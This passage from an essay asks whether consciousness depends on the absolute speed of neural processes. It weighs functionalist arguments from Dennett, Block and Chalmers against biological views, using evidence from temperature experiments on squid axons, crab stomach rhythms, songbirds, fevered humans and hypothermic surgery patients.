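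When such a cell responds, channels open and positive ions pour into its slightly alkaline interior. The letter's signatories describe this influx as a kind of shock that signals danger. For a single-celled organism in the sea, the worst danger is a torn membrane, which would let in slightly acidic seawater. The signatories suggest that the influx is itself the cell's most basic awareness of its surroundings, and that an animal's awareness arises when billions of excitable cells coordinate their responses.

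"Several milliseconds" is the closest any of these authors come to giving an absolute rate. Read literally, it is only an upper limit on response time, so it wouldn't exclude a brain that ran a thousand times faster, with cells that responded in several microseconds. It might exclude a very slow one. Plant cells also fire action potentials, which often last a second or more, and the letter contrasts placid plants with fidgety animals. But it attributes the contrast to neurons rapidly recruiting other cells to act against a threat, and how rapid that has to be depends on how quickly the threat does harm.

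Outside this debate, biologists define excitability without specifying a speed. *Origins of eukaryotic excitability* describes responses that "often" take milliseconds. *Spark or Sound* counts non-living systems as excitable too, if they return to rest after a small disturbance, react strongly to a larger one and then need time to recover. An electronic circuit can meet these criteria, so the signatories can exclude it only by requiring that the signals be carried by ions.

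They do say something quantitative about the ions. In the squid's giant axon, a fibre so wide that early researchers could put electrodes inside it, a spike changes the voltage gradient by only one part in 100,000. In the small fibres of most nervous systems, they write, the influx changes the ionic content by about 10 per cent, which makes it a better candidate for something a cell could feel. The difference comes from geometry. Changing the voltage of a fibre of radius *r* by Δ*V* requires a concentration change of at least

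Δ*c* = 2*C*Δ*V* / (*Fr*),

where *C* is the capacitance per unit area and *F* is Faraday's constant, the charge on a mole of ions. For a spike of 100 millivolts in a fibre with a radius of 0.1 micrometres, this comes to about 0.2 millimoles per litre, or 2 per cent of the sodium in a typical resting neuron. Real spikes let in several times this minimum. In a squid axon with a radius of 250 micrometres, the change is 2,500 times smaller. Time doesn't appear in the formula, so an influx that took a microsecond instead of a millisecond would change the cell's contents by the same proportion.

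Koch replied that the influx is a background condition for consciousness, like a beating heart. During a major epileptic seizure, huge numbers of positive ions flow into cortical cells, yet the patient loses consciousness. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but people who lose it remain conscious. Koch concludes that the pattern of the influx across time and neurons must matter. This is a strong objection to the view that the influx is enough for an animal's awareness. The letter answers it only partly, because its authors admit that they don't know how cells have to coordinate.

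He also imagined a universe of antimatter, in which negative ions would flow into cells and everything would work as it does here. He inferred that the flow's effect on the whole system matters, rather than the charge of the ions. A uniformly sped-up brain is similar, since one physical feature changes throughout and every causal relation stays the same. The analogy is inconclusive because the antimatter brain keeps its timing, so someone could hold that durations matter even if the sign of a charge doesn't.

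### Slow fibres and feeling

Damasio and Carvalho also tried to explain bodily feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain by appealing to unusually slow nerve fibres. Many axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up spikes. In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) point out that most fibres carrying signals about the state of the body have little or no myelin. These fibres conduct at 1 to 8 metres per second, compared with 14 to 60 for the well-insulated fibres that carry signals about the outside world. In the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the heart, lungs and gut, about 80 per cent of fibres have no myelin.

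Damasio and Carvalho suggest that the fibres carrying bodily signals lack myelin because myelin would get in the way, not because feeling requires slowness. They reject the explanation that these signals aren't urgent, since pain and threats to the body's balance plainly are. Myelin seals the membrane off from its surroundings, so ions can't move freely between the axon and the fluid around it, and chemicals in that fluid can't reach receptors along the axon's length. An unmyelinated fibre can sample the state of the body all the way along. It can also affect its neighbours without a synapse, through the currents it produces in the fluid, which is known as ephaptic transmission. Damasio and Carvalho suggest that this could help synchronise many cells and turn a cellular event into a feeling.

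On this account, slow conduction is a side effect of leaving the membrane exposed. A bare fibre can still conduct quickly if it is wide enough. Its speed grows roughly with the square root of its diameter, so going from 1 metre per second to 25 takes a fibre about 625 times as wide. The squid's giant axon has no myelin but conducts at about 25 metres per second. If exposure is what matters, that speed should not prevent feeling. The open letter treats the squid axon as a poor candidate because of its volume, not its speed.

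Ordinary pain also suggests that feeling is possible at a range of signal speeds. When people stub a toe, they often feel a sharp pain first and a dull ache about a second later. Thinly insulated fibres carry the signals for the sharp pain, and uninsulated fibres carry those for the ache. If the toe is about a metre from the spinal cord, a signal takes an eighth of a second to arrive at 8 metres per second and one second at 1 metre per second. Both are feelings, although they differ in quality, and the difference in fibres may explain this even if speed plays no part.

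Carvalho and Damasio (2021), in *Interoception and the origin of feelings*, extend the argument to direct interactions between nerves and the rest of the body. They point to bare nerve fibres, signalling without synapses, and gaps in the barrier between blood and brain that let chemicals in the blood act directly on neurons. They think these features explain why feelings seem to belong to a subject, because the nervous system is intermingled with the body it senses. Damasio and Damasio, in *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, add that consciousness would be impossible without feelings. If so, these interactions would matter to every experience, not just to hunger or pain.

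This is again a process claim, but it requires a body as well as a brain. If the chemicals, the fibres and the body's responses all ran a thousand times faster, the fibres would sample the body just as thoroughly, whereas a fast circuit with no body would have nothing to sample.

### Electromagnetic fields

The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden proposed in 2002 that consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field. In his theory, each active neuron contributes to the field, which combines their activity in one physical thing and can make neurons fire if they are already close to firing. The philosophers Jones and LaRock take a related view in *Are Qualia Computations or Substances?*, that the qualities of experience come from the brain's electrochemical substances and not from its computations.

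In a field theory, absolute speed would start to matter only if brain activity sped up by a factor approaching a million while light kept its fixed speed, because the field would then begin to lag behind the neurons. Electromagnetic effects cross a head in nanoseconds, while one cycle of a 40 hertz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds. If the rhythm ran a thousand times faster, a cycle would last 25 microseconds, and the field would still follow the neurons almost instantly.

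The field's influence on neurons is more sensitive to speed, because a membrane smooths out rapid changes. In a simple model, an influence that alternates at frequency *f* reaches the membrane voltage at a fraction

1 / √[1 + (2π*fτ*)²]

of its steady strength. With a time constant of 30 milliseconds, the fraction is 0.13 at 40 hertz. At 40,000 hertz it falls to 0.00013, so if the rhythm alone became faster, the field would lose nearly all of its effect on the neurons. If the membrane's time constant also fell a thousandfold, the fraction would go back to 0.13. McFadden's theory therefore gives someone a reason to care how fast the field changes compared with how fast neurons can respond.

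An accelerated analog circuit has an electromagnetic field too, but the field's shape depends on the layout of the wires, and chip designers try to stop the signal in one wire from disturbing its neighbours. To satisfy McFadden's theory, designers would have to let the field influence the circuit's activity as it does in a brain.

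## The functionalist reply: only relative speed matters

Functionalists can explain why speed seems so important to minds without requiring any absolute speed. A mind has to keep up with its surroundings, so how fast it must work depends on how fast they change. Dennett (1987) made this case against Searle in *Fast Thinking*. He also came surprisingly close to Searle's view, because he thought that perhaps only living brains were fast enough.

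### Why a functionalist might need biology

Dennett contrasts Searle's proposition, S, with his own, D. S is the claim that no program by itself could ever produce mental states that are about something, as a brain does. D is the claim that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the "swift, intelligent, intentional activity" of a normal human being. Dennett suspects that some people accept S because they confuse it with something like D. He considers S incoherent, given what Searle means by it. D is an ordinary factual claim, and he isn't convinced it is true, but he thinks it would be foolish to bet against it.

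His case for D starts from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Someone objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because five things on a flat surface can't all be connected to one another without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. But waiting takes time, and a creature that can't work out what is happening quickly enough to respond isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

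Dennett says that if the important events in the world unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor "without any loss". Suppose a pedestrian needs half a second to jump clear of a car that is two seconds away. In the slow world, the pedestrian needs 50 seconds and the car takes 200, so the pedestrian is just as safe. If the slowed pedestrian faced the same car in our world, it would arrive 48 seconds before the pedestrian could get clear.

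Dennett then applies the same reasoning to computers. A machine that does one thing at a time can in principle compute whatever any other computer can, but it would be far too slow at tasks such as recognising patterns. The brain has millions of channels working at once, so hardware that controls human behaviour probably has to be massively parallel too.

It isn't obvious why this hardware should be alive, since signals travel much faster in wires than in nerves. Dennett cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel electronic computers of the 1980s. Computing had become about ten times cheaper every seven years, so affordable hardware of that speed might have arrived around 2022. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronic technology could reach that speed and thought optical computing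 might be needed.

These hardware estimates are out of date. An electronic supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, and a single graphics processor can now do about that many at low precision. Dennett was also prepared to bet that anything with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, would have an organic brain controlling it. C-3PO mostly talks, and electronic computers now hold fluent conversations in real time, so the bet looks much worse than it did in 1987.

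He also makes a more speculative argument that doesn't depend on those estimates. Each neuron might use its enzymes and other large molecules to compute when to fire. The biologist Jacques Monod had written about the "cybernetic" power of a cell with hundreds or thousands of such molecular devices. If neurons do compute this way, a chip would have to simulate these molecules with electronic components that are bigger than the molecules themselves, so it might not finish its calculation before a real neuron had fired. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, adds that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation.

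If neurons compute with their molecules, biochemistry could be essential to human-like intelligence because it is fast and compact. Dennett compares a mind that lacks this speed to missile-defence software that is correct but runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. A biological naturalist who makes the process claim holds instead that the chemistry matters in itself and that its speed may be a by-product.

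The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that a neuron couldn't exploit the speed of its molecules. A molecule's change of state is tiny compared with a spike, so the cell has to spread and amplify its effect, and slow diffusion would waste the time that small size had saved. A rough calculation supports him. A fast enzyme can complete a reaction in about a microsecond. With the diffusion coefficient of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second used earlier, a protein typically takes

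(10⁻⁵)² / (2 × 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.38 seconds

to drift 10 micrometres, roughly the distance across a small cell body. Delivering the result would take nearly 400,000 times as long as producing it. The objection is weaker for molecules right beside the channels they affect, since the same protein drifts 20 nanometres in about 1.5 microseconds. Other neuroscientists were less sure than Llinás that a cell had to rely on diffusion, but they couldn't offer Dennett an alternative. He concluded that this argument for biology was inconclusive and probably hopeless.

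### Two copies of one program

Dennett also imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one could be made of beer cans and string. If the fast one takes half a second to react, the slow one takes nearly six days, so only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. Dennett says we might call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one that, though slowing down the outside world enough would remove the difference. He denies that anything mysterious happens above some critical speed.

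This makes good sense for intelligence, since a slow thinker may cope well only in a slow world. It makes less sense for experience. A dreaming person isn't using the dream to guide their body, and it would be strange if the speed of events around them determined whether the dream felt like something. Dennett discusses consciousness mostly in other writings, so his argument here doesn't settle whether the slow machine could feel anything.

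Dennett does object to Searle's separation of the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to produce behaviour. He says that, by Searle's own account, the power to produce mental states has no effect that other people could observe, even inside the body. He asks how Searle could then know that all human brains have this power, since left-handed people's brains, for example, might only imitate the brains that do. Someone who tied experience to an exact number of milliseconds would face a similar question if the fast brain did everything the normal one did.

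Block has long criticised functionalism, but he is even less concerned about speed than Dennett. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), he imagined a billion people in China with two-way radios, each following one rule from a machine table and together controlling an artificial body. He thought there was reason to doubt that this system would have any experience, but not because it would be slow. He wrote that treating time scale as all-important seemed "crudely behavioristic". He suggested that we might one day meet intelligent beings who seemed almost motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films and saw them talking to one another. They would need slowed-down films to make sense of us.

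His slow beings make it hard to insist that a mind must run at human speed. But they have each other to talk to, so they don't show that a mind could run at a different speed from everything around it.

Dennett's point concerns the speed of a mind relative to its surroundings, whereas the relative-rate claim concerns the ratios between a system's own processes. Cao connects the two by saying that the roles of many mental states depend on how they are coupled in time to other processes or to the environment. Speeding up a brain together with its body and surroundings preserves both kinds of ratio. Speeding up the brain alone disturbs its coupling to the world, but this is less of a problem than slowing it down, because a fast system can store its inputs and wait.

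### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The neural replacement argument is about experience itself. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used it against Searle in 1980. He wrote that if chips with the same inputs and outputs gradually replaced your brain cells, you would probably keep talking as you do now. He thought Searle was committed to the astonishing view that you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said. Godfrey-Smith has doubts about such replacements but acknowledges that the argument is intuitively very powerful.

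Chalmers (1995) developed the argument in detail in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" means what experiences are like). He defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experience. He defines this organisation by a system's parts, the possible states of each part, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs, without reference to durations.

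To argue that a silicon copy of you would have experience, Chalmers supposes that it would have none. Then as chips replace your neurons, your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a jump like that. If it faded, someone partway through, whom he calls Joe, would reason as well as you do but be wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only pale pink and the mildest twinge. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the supposition.

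In Searle's version, the patient knows that the experience is fading but can't say so. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could hold this new belief. The remaining neurons behave as they always did, and Searle wouldn't attribute the belief to the chips.

Chalmers's second version uses a switch. Suppose you see an apple as red and your silicon copy sees it as blue. Somewhere between the two, there must be a pair of systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the artificial version of that tenth in your head as a backup. Each time they flipped the switch, the apple would change colour for you, but you wouldn't notice, even while paying full attention. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case. He claims to have shown that rejecting his principle has very implausible consequences, but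 not to have proved the principle.

Block, in *Fading Qualia: A Response to Michael Tye* (2019), objected that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, then replacing its parts would change the experience, whatever the person said. Seth agrees, and adds that people don't always notice when their experience changes. In experiments, people have missed large changes in a scene in front of them, but they usually weren't attending to what changed, so they are less like someone staring at the apple.

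Block's charge is fair. The chips are designed to preserve every report and functional judgement, so the absence of complaints is no evidence about experience. Chalmers needs the further premise that rational, attentive people can't be badly wrong about their experience. That premise is plausible for ordinary people, whose brains are all made entirely of neurons, but a biological naturalist can reasonably ask why it should also apply to someone who is half silicon.

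Cao objects that the parts may be impossible to build. Nitric oxide passes freely through cell membranes instead of arriving only at synapses, so according to Seth's account of her argument, an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Neurons also use ATP as a signal. When a part changes its own state, it also affects how it will respond later, so Cao thinks its "output" should include those internal changes. Even if Chalmers is right that an approximate copy is enough because the brain is noisy, the copy would still have to approximate all of these effects.

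Her objection doesn't conflict with Chalmers's principle, as she points out. She asks whether another material could have a brain's organisation, while his principle concerns what a system with that organisation would experience. He says that if silicon can't copy neurons, his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Nitric oxide isn't a difficulty for the uniformly sped-up brain either, because that brain contains real nitric oxide.

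### Why a fast part can't join a slow brain

None of this yet applies to a fast brain, because every artificial part has to keep the timing of the neuron it replaces. The inputs to the cell described earlier add up because they arrive every 12.5 milliseconds and its membrane has a time constant of 30 milliseconds. A replacement that ran a thousand times faster would have a time constant of 30 microseconds. The gap between inputs would then be about 417 time constants, so the effect of each input would be gone long before the next arrived. If the original cell needed two inputs to fire, its replacement would never fire.

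An engineer could fix this by making the part store its inputs and delay its outputs. But the part would then exchange signals with the rest of the brain at the normal pace. It would calculate quickly, with long pauses between calculations, and the person's thoughts would take as long as before.

Without that fix, the stages between a normal brain and a fast one wouldn't have the same functional organisation. A brain with half its neurons running a thousand times too fast would probably have seizures or fall silent. Joe couldn't then chat at the basketball game, so it wouldn't be odd if his experience faded.

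Chalmers mentions a version of this problem as a small loophole in the switching argument, since a circuit from a much faster or slower system wouldn't work normally in yours. He proposes running the experiment on a sped-up or slowed-down version of the whole system instead. He admits that this leaves open whether a change in speed might alter experience, but says it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could do this when nothing else could.

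### Speeding up the whole

The argument for a conscious fast machine therefore needs two steps:

1. Replace every neuron with an artificial part that works at the same speed. The experience stays the same.
2. Make the whole system, together with its body and surroundings, run *k* times faster. The experience again stays the same.

People can accept either step without the other. Block and Seth have reasons to reject the first, but none of those reasons counts against applying the second directly to a living brain. The result would be the uniformly sped-up brain, which still has all its ions, chemicals and metabolism.

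The rescaling identity supports part of the second step, because it guarantees that the fast system passes through the same states in the same order. Anything those states determine, such as what the person remembers or says next, is therefore the same at corresponding moments. But the identity doesn't show that the states determine experience.

Chalmers doesn't tell this version of Joe's story, but it could involve speeding everything up by 1 per cent at a time instead of replacing parts. Reaching a thousandfold speed-up takes about 695 steps, since 1.01⁶⁹⁵ ≈ 1,000. If the fast brain has no experience, then either a single 1 per cent step switches experience off, or people at some intermediate speeds report a throbbing headache while feeling only the mildest twinge. These people still have ordinary neurons, and the neurons' relative timing is the same at every step.

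Block's charge applies here too, because the speed-up leaves every report unchanged by design. But someone who thinks silicon would lack experience can name something that disappears during the replacement, such as the flow of ions. In the speed-up, every ion still crosses the same membrane, only sooner, so a defender of the absolute-rate claim can cite only the shorter durations to explain why experience would fade.

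Someone who thinks absolute speed matters to experience must hold that two systems can differ in experience even if they have the same kinds of processes, in the same order, with the same ratios between their speeds. This view is coherent, because laws of nature contain constants that look arbitrary, such as the speed of light, and a law connecting brains to experience might contain a characteristic time.

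It is a strange law, though. Scientists define a second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium atoms. An NMDA current that decays in 43 milliseconds therefore lasts about 395 million of those periods, and in the brain running a thousand times faster it lasts about 395,000. So a requirement in seconds concerns the ratio between events in the brain and a physical standard outside it. Caesium only stands in for the constants of physics here, but it is still puzzling that a mind should depend on such a ratio. Dennett's ratio involves surroundings that affect the mind through its senses, whereas the caesium clock needn't affect the brain at all. If the clock, the brain and everything else in the universe sped up together, no measurement could reveal the change.

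Seth might refuse to consider the case. He argues that it is hard to learn about our world by "just imagining" things that its laws probably rule out, and rescaled physics certainly breaks those laws. This is a sensible warning against using the sped-up brain to predict what engineers could build. But the absolute-rate claim concerns what duration contributes when everything else stays the same. Anyone who won't consider a case where only duration changes will find it hard to explain how this claim differs from the process claim.

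### Having an experience and how long it seems

Whether a sped-up brain has any experience is a different question from how long its experiences seem to last. Suppose a brain runs a thousand times faster than normal, so that a dream that would have taken an hour takes 3.6 seconds by an outside clock. People who disagree about whether the dream seems to last an hour or 3.6 seconds still assume that there is a dream. Neither view supports the idea that the fast brain feels nothing.

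Much of the recent discussion is about how long experiences seem to last and whether this matters. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen starts from the intuition that a pain's subjective duration, rather than its clock time, affects how bad it is for the sufferer. He examines two attractive accounts of what felt duration is and argues that, although either may be correct, neither makes it plausible that felt duration in itself makes a pain worse. *The subject in subjective time* replies with thought experiments in which all of a mind's functions speed up or slow down, and argues that subjective time exists and matters to wellbeing.

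Certain birds and insects can see a light flicker when humans see a steady glow. *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience* notes that some people take this as a sign that time passes more slowly for these animals. But seeing finer divisions in time needn't make the whole seem longer, just as doubling a film's frame rate doesn't change its running time.

In the uniformly sped-up brain, whatever the person uses to judge time has sped up too. The dreamer wakes with the same memories and, if asked, still says the dream seemed to last about an hour. A functionalist will conclude that it did seem that long. Anyone who claims that it really seemed like 3.6 seconds must say that the dreamer is wrong about how long it seemed, much as Joe is wrong about his headache.

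Someone could accept that mistake and still think that the fast brain is conscious. They would hold a milder form of the absolute-rate claim, that speed affects what an experience is like but not whether there is one. A still weaker view is that a faster brain's pains are less bad because they are briefer by the clock. This view is about the value of experiences, and it is compatible with speed making no difference to how they feel.

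## What happens when the rates in living nervous tissue change

Heat, cold, drugs and evolution all change the rates of some processes in the brain, though nobody can speed up every process by the same factor. These changes happen in real neurons, so they are a useful check on thought experiments, but they are hard to interpret because each affects some processes more than others. If a warmed or drugged brain stops working, the cause could be the new speeds or the new ratios between them.

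### Warming a squid axon

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) fitted the standard equations for the spike to recordings from the squid's giant axon, mostly at a few degrees above freezing. They gave every gate a Q10 of 3. At a temperature *T*, the gates therefore run faster than at 6.3 °C by a factor of

*φ* = 3^((*T* − 6.3)/10).

At 18.5 °C, *φ* is about 3.8, and at 37 °C it is about 29. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane's capacitance and the largest currents it can pass as independent of temperature. In outline, with *I* for the total current through the channels, the equations for a warmed axon are

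*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*I*

d*m*/d*t* = *φ*[α(1 − *m*) − β*m*],

and the other two kinds of gate follow equations like the second. Now measure time in shorter units, *s* = *φt*. The equations become

*φC* d*V*/d*s* = −*I*

d*m*/d*s* = α(1 − *m*) − β*m*.

These are the equations for an axon at 6.3 °C whose capacitance is *φ* times as large. Warming the axon therefore has the same effect as speeding up everything uniformly by *φ* and then multiplying the capacitance by *φ*. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equivalence to avoid recalculating their tables for each temperature. The equivalence also separates the change in speed from the change in ratios.

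At 18.5 °C the change in ratios does little harm, and the falling part of the spike gets shorter by nearly as much as the gates speed up. At 37 °C, however, the gates have sped up 29-fold, so the sodium current has only 1/29 of the time to charge the membrane before the sodium channels shut and the potassium channels open. According to *An open-source framework for predicting ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026), the squid model stops firing at this temperature. If the capacitance had also fallen 29-fold, the axon would have fired normally, 29 times as fast.

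Huxley suggested that warm axons fail because potassium currents overwhelm the sodium currents. Ganguly, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Thermal block of action potentials is primarily due to voltage-dependent potassium currents* by simulating a spike travelling from a cold stretch of axon into a warm one. The approaching spike opened potassium channels in the warm stretch so quickly that the outflow of potassium cancelled it. The result held when the pumps, the largest currents and the resistance inside the axon also varied with temperature. Both this explanation and the 2026 framework's have the gates becoming too fast for the membrane, but the framework attributes the failure to depolarisation block, in which a cell's voltage stays too high for it to fire again.

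How easily a neuron fires also depends on which gates speed up. In the model in *Thermal Impact on Spiking Properties in Hodgkin-Huxley Neuron with Synaptic Stimulus*, speeding up only the opening of sodium channels makes the neuron easier to fire, while speeding up only sodium inactivation and the potassium channels makes it harder.

Real axons fail in the heat as well. *The living state* (2019) describes this heat block in both plant and animal cells, and squid axons recover from it when they cool down. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz noticed in 1949 that the squid axon stops conducting at the temperature that suits mammalian nerve best. Mammalian nerves fail at the temperature where squid axons are most responsive (Rosenthal 2002). Each kind of nerve works in the temperature range where its own processes are in balance. The 2026 framework's cortical model, whose gating rates come from measurements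 near body temperature, fires normally at 37 °C.

Mammals, however, have little margin for such changes. *Typical gray matter axons in mammalian brain fail to conduct action potentials* found that thin axons in the brain no longer reliably conduct every spike at fever-like temperatures.

Warming does not affect all of a neuron's properties equally. *Interdependence of cellular and network properties in respiratory rhythmogenesis* gives a usual Q10 (the factor by which a rate changes per 10 °C of warming) of 1 to 3 for gating, while capacitance rises by about 0.3 per cent per degree. Diffusion in water speeds up by about a third for every 10 °C. A warmed neuron is therefore a poor model of one in which every process speeds up equally. An isolated axon presumably has no experience, but its failure when warmed shows how warming could disrupt a whole brain, and with it experience, even if absolute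 speed made no difference.

### A crab's stomach rhythm at different temperatures

Some nervous systems do stay in balance over a wide range of temperatures. The crab *Cancer borealis* has a small cluster of neurons that controls its stomach. Three groups of these neurons fire in a repeating sequence, called the pyloric rhythm, to filter food. The rhythm continues after researchers move the cluster to a dish.

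In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed seven of these preparations from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second. They also measured each group's phase, the fraction of the cycle that has passed when it starts or stops firing. A group that starts half a second into a two-second cycle has a phase of 0.25. The phases hardly changed, and when the researchers stretched the voltage recordings to the same cycle length, the traces from different temperatures almost coincided.

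This is the closest that living tissue comes to a uniform speed-up, at least in its voltages. The processes producing those voltages changed by very different amounts. Over 16 °C, a process with a given Q10 changes by a factor of Q10^1.6:

| In the crab's stomach circuit | Q10 | Change from 7 to 23 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 | × 3.8 |
| Opening rate of the A current | 3.00 | × 5.8 |
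| Inactivation rate of the A current | 3.78 | × 8.4 |
| Opening rate of the h current | 3.36 | × 7.0 |
| Size of the inhibitory currents | 2.29 | × 3.8 |
| Leakiness of the membrane | 1.56 | × 2.0 |

The phases hold because some of these changes cancel out. After a neuron has been inhibited, its h current helps it fire again, while its A current delays that firing. Warming strengthens and speeds up both currents. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* (2024), Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues blocked the h current with caesium. Several phases shifted, and two of them shifted further with warming. Warming also sped up the rhythm less, with a Q10 of about 1.35 instead of 1.75.

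This balance isn't automatic. Tang and colleagues built 1,270 model neurons that fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C, each with a different mix of channels, and gave all their gates a Q10 of 2. Only 60.5 per cent kept bursting down to 7 °C and sped up steadily with warming. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* modelled the whole circuit, which meant choosing 31 maximal conductances and 24 Q10 values. Random choices almost never gave a rhythm that kept its phases, so the researchers used an optimisation program to find good combinations. Evolution presumably selected for such combinations too, because crabs in shallow summer water can go from 8 to 24 °C in a single day.

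Nobody has reason to think that a few stomach neurons are conscious, but warmer water warms the crab's whole nervous system. If crabs are conscious and experience requires a narrow range of speeds, a crab might lose and regain experience within a day. A defender of the absolute-rate claim could accept this or allow a wider range.

The claim that relative rates matter must also allow for some variation. Relative to the rhythm, the A current inactivates more than twice as fast at 23 °C as at 7 °C. If every ratio had to stay exactly the same, warming would threaten a crab's experience as much as if absolute speed mattered.

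### Slower birdsong and shorter minutes

A zebra finch's song contains a phrase that lasts half a second to a second and usually varies in length by only about 1 per cent. To find out which part of the brain sets this pace, Long and Fee attached a 0.7-gram cooling device above a region called HVC (*Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, 2008). HVC drives a second region, RA, which controls the muscles for singing.

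Cooling HVC slowed the song of all ten birds, lengthening it by 17 to 45 per cent. On average, the song lengthened by about 2.8 per cent per degree of cooling, and the individual sounds hardly changed except in length. Cooling RA by about 10 °C had no detectable effect on the song's timing once Long and Fee had allowed for the slight cooling of HVC. It did slow RA's neurons, whose idle firing rate fell by a factor of 2.5 in anaesthetised birds.

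Long and Fee suggest that HVC's neurons activate one another in a chain, and that cooling adds a small delay at each step. RA follows HVC's pace. So the speed of the same kind of chemistry can determine a behaviour's timing in one brain region and barely affect it in another. If something similar were true of experience, only some regions would need to run at a particular speed.

The silent gaps in the song lengthened about 12 per cent more than the syllables did. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that cooling HVC by up to 5 °C also lengthened the syllables of seven male canaries, but that further cooling broke many syllables into shorter pieces.

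Finches also sing at different speeds in ordinary life. *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* found that their brain temperature varies with the time of day and with whether they are singing to another bird, and that tempo changes by about 3 per cent per degree. None of these studies can show whether the song feels slower to the bird. In the cooling experiments, most of the bird's brain stayed warm, so it heard its slow song with a brain working at close to normal speed.

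A fever warms the whole brain, and people who have one can still report how long something seems to last. In the early 1930s, the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his feverish wife to count to 60 at one number per second, and found that she counted faster when her temperature was higher. John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak reviewed such experiments in 1995 and found that, in nearly all of them, subjective time ran faster when people were warmer. They had less evidence about cooling. *Frequency matters*, a 2023 review, describes the effect as perhaps the simplest and most reliable finding about how people's estimates of time can shorten or lengthen. It is most reliable for intervals between a few seconds and a minute or so.

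In a more recent experiment, van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019) taught people a time interval and then warmed them in a bath (*Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*). The participants underestimated the interval as their body temperature rose.

*Effect of Exercise-Related Factors on the Perception of Time* describes the usual explanation, which is that the brain has a pacemaker whose pulses come faster when it is warm. If the pacemaker normally produces 10 pulses a second, a person learns to treat 600 pulses as a minute. When warming speeds it up by 5 per cent, the 600 pulses take about 57 seconds, so the person announces the end of the minute too early.

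This result depends on comparing the brain with an outside clock. If the outside clock also ran 5 per cent faster, 600 pulses would again last one minute by that clock. The experiments therefore don't show that felt duration depends on speed in seconds. They fit the functionalist view of the sped-up dreamer, on which a dream seems to last an hour if it contains an hour's worth of brain activity. The evidence is limited because the temperature changes are small, being hot is unpleasant and distracting, and people might count too fast without any change in experience.

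A more basic observation is that experience survives these changes. People are usually awake at body temperatures from about 32 to 40 °C, although they may be confused at either end. With the cortical model's Q10 of 2.3, gates at 40 °C run faster than at 32 °C by a factor of

2.3^0.8 ≈ 1.9.

If experience requires ion channels to work at a certain speed, that speed must be able to vary almost twofold. This is a stronger result than anything from crabs or finches, because people can tell us that they are conscious. The range is still very small compared with a thousandfold speed-up.

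### Brains cold enough to fall silent

Surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation to repair the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart. They cool the patient first so that the brain needs less oxygen. Some teams also use an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to see when that activity stops.

Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, followed 109 patients through cooling. On average, the EEG began to show unusual repeating waves at 29.6 °C, changed to burst suppression, in which bursts of activity alternate with near silence, at 24.4 °C, and went silent at 17.8 °C. Patients varied a great deal. Only 60 per cent had a silent EEG by the time they reached 18 °C or had cooled for 30 minutes, and silence was certain only below 12.5 °C. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review of How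 Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals*, gives an even wider range, from 7.2 to 23.1 °C, for temperatures measured in the gullet.

Cooling does more than slow the brain down. At 17.8 °C, gates with a Q10 of 2.3 work about five times more slowly than at 37 °C. If the whole brain slowed uniformly by that factor, everything in it would last five times as long. *Etiology of Burst Suppression EEG Patterns* describes recordings from 11 patients in which the silences between bursts of EEG activity grew longer as the cooling deepened but the bursts grew shorter, whereas uniform slowing would have lengthened both.

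The brain's activity doesn't depend on temperature alone, either. As patients cooled, the cortex stopped responding to nerve stimulation before the bursts disappeared. In the second part of their study, Stecker and colleagues found that the nerve responses were also the first to return during warming, followed by the bursts and then a continuous EEG. So a brain can behave differently at the same temperature, and with roughly the same gating speeds, depending on what has just happened to it. The interruption to the blood supply probably explains part of this, since responses took longer to return after longer interruptions.

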